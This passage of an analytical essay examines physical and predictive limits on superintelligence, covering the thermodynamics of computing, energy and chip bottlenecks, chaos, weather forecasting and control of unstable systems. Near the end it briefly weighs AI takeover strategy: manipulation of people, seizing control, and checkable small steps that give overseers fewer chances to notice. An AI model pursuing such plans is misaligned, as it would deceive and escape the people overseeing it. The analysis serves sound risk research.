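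The formula assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Erasing a more predictable bit can take less energy. Refrigerating the computer does not save energy, at least on Earth. An erasure at 3 kelvins produces a hundredth as much heat as one at 300 kelvins, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 times that smaller amount of energy to pump the heat out into a room at 300 kelvins, so the total stays the same.

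### How far would brute force get?

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. At Landauer's minimum for room temperature, that is enough to erase about 4 × 10^54 bits. If a search erased only one bit per candidate, a year of the Sun's entire output could power a search through about 2^181 candidates. That assumption is very generous, since testing a candidate usually takes thousands of operations.

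| Energy supply | Energy per erased bit | Largest space it could search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world's electricity for a year | A billion times Landauer's minimum | 2^105 |
| The world's electricity for a year | Landauer's minimum | 2^135 |
| The Sun's output for a year | Landauer's minimum | 2^181 |
| 100 billion Suns for 10 billion years | Landauer's minimum | 2^251 |

The amount in the last row would not be enough to try every 256-bit encryption key. For the travelling salesman problem, the Sun's yearly output would be enough to try every round trip through 45 cities, but not 46. The solver Concorde could solve a problem with 85,900 cities on ordinary processors only because it never listed all the round trips. Brute force fails on problems of modest size however much power is available, so an intelligent system has to get almost all of its results by using structure in the problem.

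### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input can always be worked out from its output.

A computer can avoid the AND gate by using a gate with three inputs, X, Y and Z, and three outputs. The gate passes X and Y through unchanged, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends up as X AND Y. Since X and Y are still there, running the gate again restores Z to 0. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to blank without erasing anything.

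In principle, a computation needs no minimum amount of energy, so the table above is not an absolute limit. But the method takes a lot of memory if the computer keeps every intermediate result. A computer with less memory can save occasional checkpoints and recompute the results between them, but this takes more steps. With room for 11 checkpoints, Bennett's method can carry a calculation through 1,024 stages without erasing anything, but it takes 59,049 moves.

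Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out when this extra work saves energy. At any finite speed, reversible moves also lose some energy, so the best schedule often mixes them with erasures. Suppose that a reversible move uses one unit of energy, erasing a checkpoint uses eight, and memory can hold four checkpoints. Erasing every old checkpoint uses 36 units for every four stages of the calculation. The best schedule uses 17, with nine reversible moves and one erasure. If erasing a checkpoint uses less energy than a reversible move, the best schedule erases every old checkpoint.

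Running a computer more slowly also saves energy. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how Hannah Earley calculated the relationship between a reversible computer's speed and its heat. If the heat per step is proportional to the speed, 100 chips running at a hundredth of full speed do the same work as one chip at full speed and produce a hundredth of the heat. Much AI computation splits easily across many chips, so it suits this approach. A calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one would take 100 times as long.

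The first working chips save much less than this. In 2025, Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded, tested a chip that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes computing with electron spins and calculates that improved versions of existing devices could use less energy per gate than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has yet built a computer this way.

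Reversible computing changes the energy needed for each step but does not reduce the number of steps, so a search through 2^n candidates still has to examine 2^n candidates. Real computers also make errors, and removing an error means erasing the information about what went wrong.

### How energy limits speed

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found a limit that applies to reversible computers too. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches a clearly different state only when these parts have moved out of step with one another, which takes longer if the energies are low. For a long series of different states, the limit is

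changes of state per second ≤ 2E/h

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. This is about 3 × 10^33 changes a second for each joule, as Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, point out. A system that only flips back and forth between two states can go twice as fast, and Lloyd uses this higher rate.

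The computer can reuse this energy for one operation after another. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total rate of operations, because each processor then runs more slowly. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers can reach the limit if one counts only the energy that operates their gates, and that biological information processing is far slower.

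The theorem limits changes of state, and a computer can perform more operations than it makes changes of state, although most writers treat each operation as one change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that carries out any number of operations while passing through only a few clearly different states. The whole computation takes about as long as the minimum time to flip a single bit with the same energy. However, the system needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so its size grows with the length of the computation. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a firm limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

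### Memory and the speed of light

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on density in 1981. An object that fits inside a sphere of radius R, and whose total energy is E, can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E includes the energy equivalent of the object's mass (mc²). For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Bekenstein's argument concerned black holes. If an object held more than this, lowering it into a black hole could reduce the total disorder in the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

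Ordinary objects fall far short of this limit. A kilogram of matter has about 10^25 atomic nuclei, so storing one bit on each would use only about one part in 10^17 of it. Much of that memory would still be hard to use. In Lloyd's example, reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take about 3,000 years.

The other limit that Jordan's argument requires is the speed of light, c. A signal needs at least d/c seconds to cross a distance d. Light travels only about 10 centimetres in one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, and a signal takes at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. A bigger computer can do more work, but signals take longer to travel between its parts.

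This delay still allows machines to be much larger than a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light. Light could therefore cross a computer 450 kilometres wide in the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross a human brain.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined the limits to see what a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do. His "ultimate laptop" uses all of its mass as energy for computing. He also considered a more ordinary version that stores a bit on each nucleus, and one squeezed into a black hole:

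| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Condition of the matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | Radiation at about 600 million kelvins |
| Ordinary matter | About 10^40 | About 10^25 | Atoms |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 | Gone in about 10^−19 seconds |

Lloyd compared the first machine's memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and did not suggest that anyone could build the machine. The power needed to correct its errors would be enough to rule it out in practice. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the power of the Sun. Each bit could also flip billions of times before a signal crossed the machine, so the laptop would be useful mainly for work that splits into independent parts.

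*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits how precisely any clock can measure time. This would make the maximum speed of computation about a thousand times lower than Lloyd's limit for parallel work, and about a billion times lower for work done one step at a time.

Even a kilogram of ordinary matter would be a very powerful computer. At 10^40 operations a second, it could carry out about 2^158 operations in a year. An exponential search would soon need more than that as the problem grew, but most useful computation is not exponential search.

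### A computer the size of the universe

Two years later, Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), asked how many operations all the matter in the universe could have carried out since the Big Bang. He multiplied the density of matter by the volume that light could have crossed, converted the mass to energy and applied the Margolus–Levitin limit. For a universe with roughly the density of ours, the answer simplifies to

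operations ≈ (age of the universe ÷ Planck time)²

Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. He got this figure by dividing the universe's age by the Planck time and squaring the result. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. He estimated the universe's memory at 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. He rounded freely, and the gravitational figure depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists do not yet have.

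For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had ever built had carried out no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

If each of the 10^120 operations tested one candidate, the universe could have tested about 2^399 candidates. A puzzle with 400 yes-or-no choices has more possible answers than that. Quantum search could at best double the exponent, which would raise the limit to about 800 choices.

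### How close are today's chips to the limits?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that modern computers use about a billion times Landauer's minimum. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing reversible circuits, puts the energy of switching a standard chip component at about a million times the minimum. The figures probably differ because one operation in a working computer involves many switches and the movement of data between processor and memory.

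The number of computations per unit of electricity doubled about every year and a half for more than six decades, according to a study by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues that Thumann and Soloveichik cite. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take 30 years. It would greatly help an AI system that runs millions of copies of itself, but it would barely help with an exponential search.

*RENESIS* adds that chip designers can benefit from reversible logic long before they approach Landauer's limit. When a standard chip discards a bit, it loses the full switching energy, which is more than the theoretical minimum. A reversible circuit can recover part of that energy, but *RENESIS* notes that the savings are roughly proportional to the loss of speed.

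### Is the brain already near the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit, that is enough power to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. A common estimate is that the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, pass on 10^14 to 10^15 signals a second. The brain therefore uses roughly 7 million to 70 million times Landauer's minimum for each signal.

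This does not settle how efficient the brain is, because one signal at a synapse may do the work of many simple operations. In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, partly because nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions across their membranes after firing. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, disagreed in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), arguing that a synapse does something like a low-precision multiplication, which takes many elementary steps. A fast and reliable step needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum, and sending signals along wires uses still more. From this he concluded that the brain is close to the practical limit for a computer that erases its bits.

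Critics objected that Cannell had treated the energy requirements of particular designs as laws of physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argued this in detail. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier between 0 and 1, but a computer can in principle recover the energy used to raise it. Thermodynamics also doesn't require a fixed amount of energy for each millimetre a signal travels.

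The critics are right about the fundamental limit. Bérut and colleagues' experiment supports them because it reached Landauer's minimum using a particle as a physical memory, though only when the erasure was slow. Cannell's claim is more plausible if it covers only fast, compact machines built from known materials, and the evidence on that narrower question is less clear.

In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay on what no superintelligence could do, Raye also claims that human brains approach physical limits, and calls the Margolus–Levitin bound "another severe ceiling". The bound does not seem severe for a machine trying to outthink people, since a kilogram of ordinary matter could carry out about 10^25 times as many operations a second as a brain has synaptic signals. Raye accepts that a superintelligence would not need exotic computers, and that better use of existing ones alone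 could produce a huge amount of knowledge.

Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, a computer could use far more power than a brain. At the brain's efficiency, a 100-megawatt data centre could do the work of five million brains. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much superintelligence would cost to run.

### Would a superintelligence need more energy than civilization has?

Two neuroscientists have argued that the cost would be prohibitive. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

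power = power of one brain × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people the AI has to match, and s is how far it must surpass them. The estimate uses 12 watts for the brain and 8 million for G, assuming that about 1% of people work mainly on planning and coordination and spend a tenth of their lives on it. It sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

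Their value for f comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million nerve cells took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. Scaling this up to a human brain, they put f at 2.7 × 10^14. The AI would then need 7.8 × 10^22 watts, more than ten billion times the generating capacity of the United States. If it had to surpass only one person and ran a thousand times more efficiently than the simulation, it would still need about 10^13 watts, or eight times US capacity.

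Stiefel and Coggan's calculation contains two mistakes. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the simulation ran about 3 × 10^4 times slower than a brain, but they use 3 × 10^5. They also say that a simulated human brain would draw 2.7 gigawatts before correcting for speed. That is about 2 × 10^8 times the power of a real brain, but they use 9 × 10^8 in their formula. With both figures corrected, the optimistic case needs about 230 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth of existing US generating capacity.

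A more basic problem is the assumption that an AI must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, but multiplying two numbers does not. Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI would not have to copy the brain's structure, but they assume that clever programming could not provide "shortcuts" that reduce the amount of computation.

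AI systems have since done some of the hardest intellectual work with far less power. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 produced tokens worth about $6.5 million at public prices. If all that money had gone on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the agents would have drawn an average of about 740 megawatts for 88 hours, less than a thousandth of US generating capacity. The true figure was probably much lower, since most of the price of a token pays for other things. Mathematics is only one domain, and Stiefel and Coggan do not count success in limited domains, but they give no reason why other kinds of thinking should take billions of times more energy.

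Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that computers modelled more closely on biology could make it feasible. By their formula, an AI that surpasses 8 million people threefold would need 288 megawatts if it were as efficient as the brain, and a single large data centre can use that much.

### Electricity, cooling and chips

AI developers may run short of power stations, cooling equipment or chips long before they reach any fundamental limit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Steady growth would bring their use to about 550 terawatt-hours in 2026. This is an average of 62 gigawatts, as much power as three billion human brains use.

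That growth is about 15% a year. If the computation chips do per joule also kept growing 1.6-fold a year, in line with Koomey's historical trend, data centres could expand their total computing about 1.8-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing in AI has recently grown much faster, at 3.75-fold a year. AI can outgrow data centres as a whole by taking a larger share of their power, but only until it uses most of that power. After that, growth has to come from new power stations or more efficient chips.

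Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as 80 electric room heaters, and needs liquid cooling because air can't carry the heat away fast enough. Chip supply is tight because only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how shortages like these could hold back an AI whose software is improving quickly. The model has two thresholds, one for general AI, with broad competence across many important tasks, and one for superintelligence. Burtsev defines physical headroom as

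headroom = computing available when the software for general AI is ready ÷ computing needed to run it

If headroom is below 1, the software has to wait for hardware. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as general AI, that the supply grows by about 28% a year, and that the software takes about 12 years to get from one threshold to the other. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of real requirements. They imply roughly the following delays:

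| Headroom | Delay to general AI | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 1 year | 8 years |

Hardware matters more when software improves faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from general AI to superintelligence in about five months. With a headroom of 8, the computing supply would still have to grow more than twelvefold, which would take ten years at 28% a year. Software progress this fast could therefore produce a design for a superintelligence before anyone has enough chips to run it.

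The delay depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, though. If the supply of computing grew 3.75-fold a year, the ten-year wait would shrink to less than two years. It would also shrink if the AI found ways to run on less computing, which a software explosion would presumably make it good at.

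## How far ahead can a superintelligence predict?

Chips, power and better algorithms let an AI think more, but no amount of thinking can supply the information that some forecasts need. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew where everything in the universe was and what forces acted on it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, respond with chaos theory. Even if the laws of physics fully determine the future, nobody ever knows the present state exactly, and in a chaotic system even small errors in that knowledge soon make a forecast useless.

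### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at size E has grown to about E × e^(Lt) after time t, where L is the rate of growth. The prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages, is therefore about

horizon = (1/L) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors double every day, so their exponential growth rate, L, is about 0.69 per day. Suppose also that the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the forecast horizon is 6.9/L, or about ten days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds another ten days, and ten more would require a further thousandfold improvement.

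Chaos is a minor obstacle to prediction when errors take a long time to grow compared with how far ahead someone needs to predict. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Measuring the orbits a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by some 35 million years.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) applies the same formula to AI agents and argues that no agent can calculate its own horizon in every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch. In practice, an agent could estimate its horizon as weather centres do, by comparing its old forecasts with what happened.

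### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, uses three games to illustrate how far an intelligence could surpass human skill. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but chess leaves plenty of room for improvement. Parts of pinball are so hard to predict that no intelligence could play them well.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a simplified table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand with gaps D of 5 centimetres between them, and the ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of where the forecaster expected:

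1. The disk is curved, so the ball meets a surface whose angle differs from the expected one by at least d/R.
2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least D × 2d/R, which is 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The calculation needs only school geometry, and a superintelligence could do it no better than a student who had the same measurements.

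Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle does forbid anyone to fix both the position and the momentum of a ball exactly, but the restriction is far looser for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise leaves an error of about 6 × 10^−18 metres, much less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The atom's width is a practical limit, which comes from the fact that balls, disks and measuring instruments consist of vibrating atoms. The conclusion hardly changes:

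| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| The quantum limit for this ball | 22 |

Measuring to the quantum limit instead of to an atom's width is nearly 20 million times more precise, and it adds ten bounces to the prediction. All 22 bounces would take little more than a second.

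### Why weather may have a fixed limit

In ordinary chaos, a better measurement always lets you predict at least slightly further ahead. This may not be true of the weather. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids obey exact laws but that no observer could distinguish them from systems with real randomness. He estimated that the atmosphere could be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

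Weather forecasts have a fixed limit because small things in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A cloud lasts minutes or hours, while an area of high pressure lasts for days. An error about one cloud soon becomes an error about a whole storm, and then about the weather over a continent. Suppose an error takes eight days to grow through the largest scale, four through the next, two through the next, and so on. Measuring each finer scale then extends the forecast by half as much as the one before. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, never exceeds 16 days, even with perfect instruments.

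Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, turned this idea into a formula. They let the growth rate rise as the error E shrinks, in proportion to E^(−β), and got

horizon = (tolerated error^β − initial error^β) ÷ (aβ)

where a and β are constants. As the initial error approaches zero, the horizon approaches a fixed number. Brisch and Kantz read the growth rates for a US weather model off a published chart and found that a = 0.1 and β = 0.63 fitted well, with time in days and a tolerated error of 1. The maximum is then 1/0.063, or just under 16 days. The table compares this with ordinary chaos in which errors double every day:

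| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Horizon in ordinary chaos | Horizon by Brisch and Kantz's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth | 3.3 days | 12.2 days |
| A thousandth | 10 days | 15.7 days |
| A millionth | 20 days | 15.9 days |
| A billionth | 30 days | 15.9 days |

Estimates of the limit on weather prediction have ranged from 7 days in the 1950s to about 15 in a 2019 study. Vonich and Hakim mention detailed simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory which guarantees an eventual loss of predictability doesn't determine how quickly it happens. The timing has to be estimated from models of the atmosphere, which can be wrong.

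### Has machine learning broken the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be much further away. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about the size of the usual errors in weather measurements, but they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of forecasts that ran longer, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

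Nobody can forecast this way, because finding the right starting conditions requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and offer the result as proof that such starting conditions exist. But the adjustments may partly cancel out GraphCast's faults. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

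Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for doubt in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and one could usefully "predict" the past for 6.5 days, against 9.1 days for the future. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere. Friction and mixing wipe out small differences as time goes forward, so even the smallest errors grow rapidly in a calculation that runs backwards.

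Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the weather records used for training, which are coarse and omit most of the small, fast motions through which errors grow. In a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect, the very fast growth of very small errors. Networks trained on the complete data did show something like it, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that steps ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that steps ahead one hour at a time does so for only 2 days.

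*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. These models were also poor at reproducing the fast early growth of small errors, although the test covered only one starting date. A model can evidently forecast next week's weather very well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is. GraphCast's 27.5-day figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone could ever forecast daily weather a month ahead.

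### An extra day of warning

AI has made weather forecasts much better without changing the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In August 2026 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's hurricane model, whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the gain as an extra day of warning. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) explains that the model learns from past weather records and forecasts both a storm's path and its strength. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September the model had beaten even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths that season, by up to 30% at five days.

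By 2019, general weather forecasts were useful up to about ten days ahead, after gaining about a day per decade, according to Brisch and Kantz. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting today's measurement errors by a factor of ten would extend this to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. On these figures, a superintelligence with much better instruments could extend the useful range of forecasts by about half and make forecasts within that range far more accurate. These improvements would matter more to a city deciding whether to evacuate than where the final limit lies.

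Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, but current AI models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that the forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today, whereas a neural network learns patterns that carry over from one region or season to another.

Some things can also be predicted much further ahead than the daily weather. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, lists El Niño among the large, slow patterns that forecasters can predict more than two weeks ahead. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson write that the averages of chaotic systems are often predictable when the details are not. They add that in some systems the averages also drift chaotically,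 which rules out forecasting them too.

### People, markets and politics

Nobody has measured L for a society, and there may be no single number to measure. The case against long-range social prediction rests on a looser argument, which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both at Harvard, made in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022). A chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules, so looking further ahead keeps helping. In business or politics, much of the relevant information is hidden and small accidents can have large effects, so Barak and Edelman concluded that extra thinking helps less and less as plans get longer. They expected AI to have its largest advantage in short-term tasks, and thought that people who used AI as a tool for those tasks could compete with an AI that had long-term plans.

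The horizon formula supports the first half of this. If uncertainty about a political contest doubled every month, halving the initial uncertainty would add only one month of foresight. But diminishing returns can still add up to a decisive lead. Someone who can predict six months ahead has a large advantage over someone who can predict three, and the formula gives no reason to think that people are already close to the limit. Barak and Edelman's conclusion also requires that the tools be about as good as the rival AI at short-range work, and that people can trust those tools.

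The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, reported that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. ForecastBench, a test maintained by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters by the average squared error of their probabilities. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

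If an AI matched the best human forecasters, that would not show how much more forecasts could improve. Even an ideal forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, and no one knows how much of politics is similarly unpredictable.

Markets are also hard to predict because traders change prices when they act on forecasts. If an AI predicts that a share will rise tomorrow and buys it today, the price rises today and the opportunity disappears. Rivals with similar systems make predictable patterns disappear even faster. But a trader can profit without seeing far ahead or being right very often. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets of the same size has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead.

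*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a claim similar to Barak and Edelman's, but starts from an idea of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, that achieving a goal means keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. The paper argues that the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described applies to the possible outcomes too, so no physical computer could evaluate them all. But achieving a goal doesn't require evaluating them all. A thermostat fits Ashby's definition well, and it keeps a room within limits without listing the possible movements of the air. The paper also accepts that language models absorb a sense of what is relevant from human writing, which gives them a learned way to avoid evaluating every possibility.

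Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. Single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether this affects the brain as a whole is an open question. If it does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond to a message. A commenter on the forum copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that human manipulators already do well without such precise predictions. Manipulators can also improve their odds by targeting many people. If each recipient of a fraudulent message has a 2% chance of falling for it, the sender can't tell who will, but with 1,000 independent recipients the chance that nobody does is about two in a billion.

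### Acting instead of predicting

An agent that can intervene often has no need of a long forecast. A metre-long stick that stands on someone's palm a twentieth of a degree from vertical will fall in about two seconds if the hand stays still. Many people can balance one for a minute, because they see it tilt and move their hand. They only have to predict the stick for as long as it takes them to react. In general, an agent can keep an unstable system on course if

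reaction time < (1/L) × ln(largest error it can correct ÷ smallest error it can detect)

This is the horizon formula with the reaction time in place of the length of the whole plan. Suppose a machine could locate the ball on Heninger's pinball table to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it by up to a millimetre before each bounce. A typical bounce would increase an error of a tenth of a millimetre to about half a millimetre, and the next nudge would remove most of it. The machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, although without the nudges a forecast would fail after three bounces.

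Instability can even help an agent control a system, because it magnifies small pushes. A nudge of a hundredth of a millimetre moves the pinball about 6 millimetres four bounces later. In the early 1980s NASA's engineers used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to send a satellite on to a comet, a trip it did not have the fuel to make directly. The agent has to know the system's state more precisely than the size of the push to aim it, so it can control effects only as far ahead as it can predict them.

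A superintelligence can also remove the chaos. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically when left alone. Vibrating it fast enough holds it upright without any forecasting. Heninger observes that professional pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up ramps that return it to them, so it rarely goes near the disks. A commenter on the forum copy of the pinball essay thought that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to escape.

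The remaining option is to choose plans that work in most futures. A city with a large reservoir does not need to know which summers will be dry. An agent that can try three independent plans, each with a 60% chance of success, has a 94% chance that at least one works. One forum commenter argued that users of an AI that only answers questions would ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves.

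*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if chaotic systems made planning impossible, humans could not plan either. The argument from chaos limits a superintelligence to roughly human level only if people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns. Weather is a good test of this because governments have funded large forecasting centres for decades, and AI models still extracted considerably more predictive information from the existing records.

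### Where control fails

Controlling an unstable system requires measuring and correcting it frequently. A person on Earth could not balance a stick on Mars, because signals take minutes and the stick falls in seconds. An AI could send a copy of itself to Mars to balance the stick, but it would then rely on the copy to carry out the plan. Controlling a large system also takes enough sensors and enough places to push. The atmosphere magnifies small pushes just as the pinball table does, but no one could use this to steer a hurricane a week ahead without measuring the air in great detail over much of the globe.

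One commenter on the forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that defenders can be much less intelligent than an agent and still cancel the disturbances it causes if they notice and correct them quickly, unless the agent disables them. Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable by randomising their choices. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a fair die loses a third of the rounds on average, whoever the opponent is. Randomising works for the timing of a security patrol, but an organisation can't make most of its decisions at random.

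The same commenter suggested that if chaos in people's minds forced an AI to keep renewing its influence over them, a few days in the countryside without devices might break that influence. That would not help anyone who had already handed over money or a password.

Correction is also impossible when an action can't be undone. Nobody can recall a virus after releasing it, and an AI that expects people to shut it down after one failed attempt to seize control can't learn from the failure. It has to rely on prediction for steps like these, and chaos and hidden information limit what it can predict. Plans made of small steps that it can check and reverse would serve it better, but they take longer and give people more chances to notice them.

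## Can reasoning replace experiments?

The more an agent can work out from what it already knows, the less it has to observe and test. Some people who worry about superintelligence expect it to need very little data, because it would learn far more from each observation than people do. Others think that existing data lacks much of what it would need to know, so someone would have to run laboratory experiments to find out.

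### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky argued for the first view in his 2008 short story "That Alien Message", in which the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, with timing that makes sense only as seen from Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. After a month and a half, they have a grid of about four million digits, and the changes stop for ten years. By the time a second grid arrives, physicists have guessed that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second grid fits that guess. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

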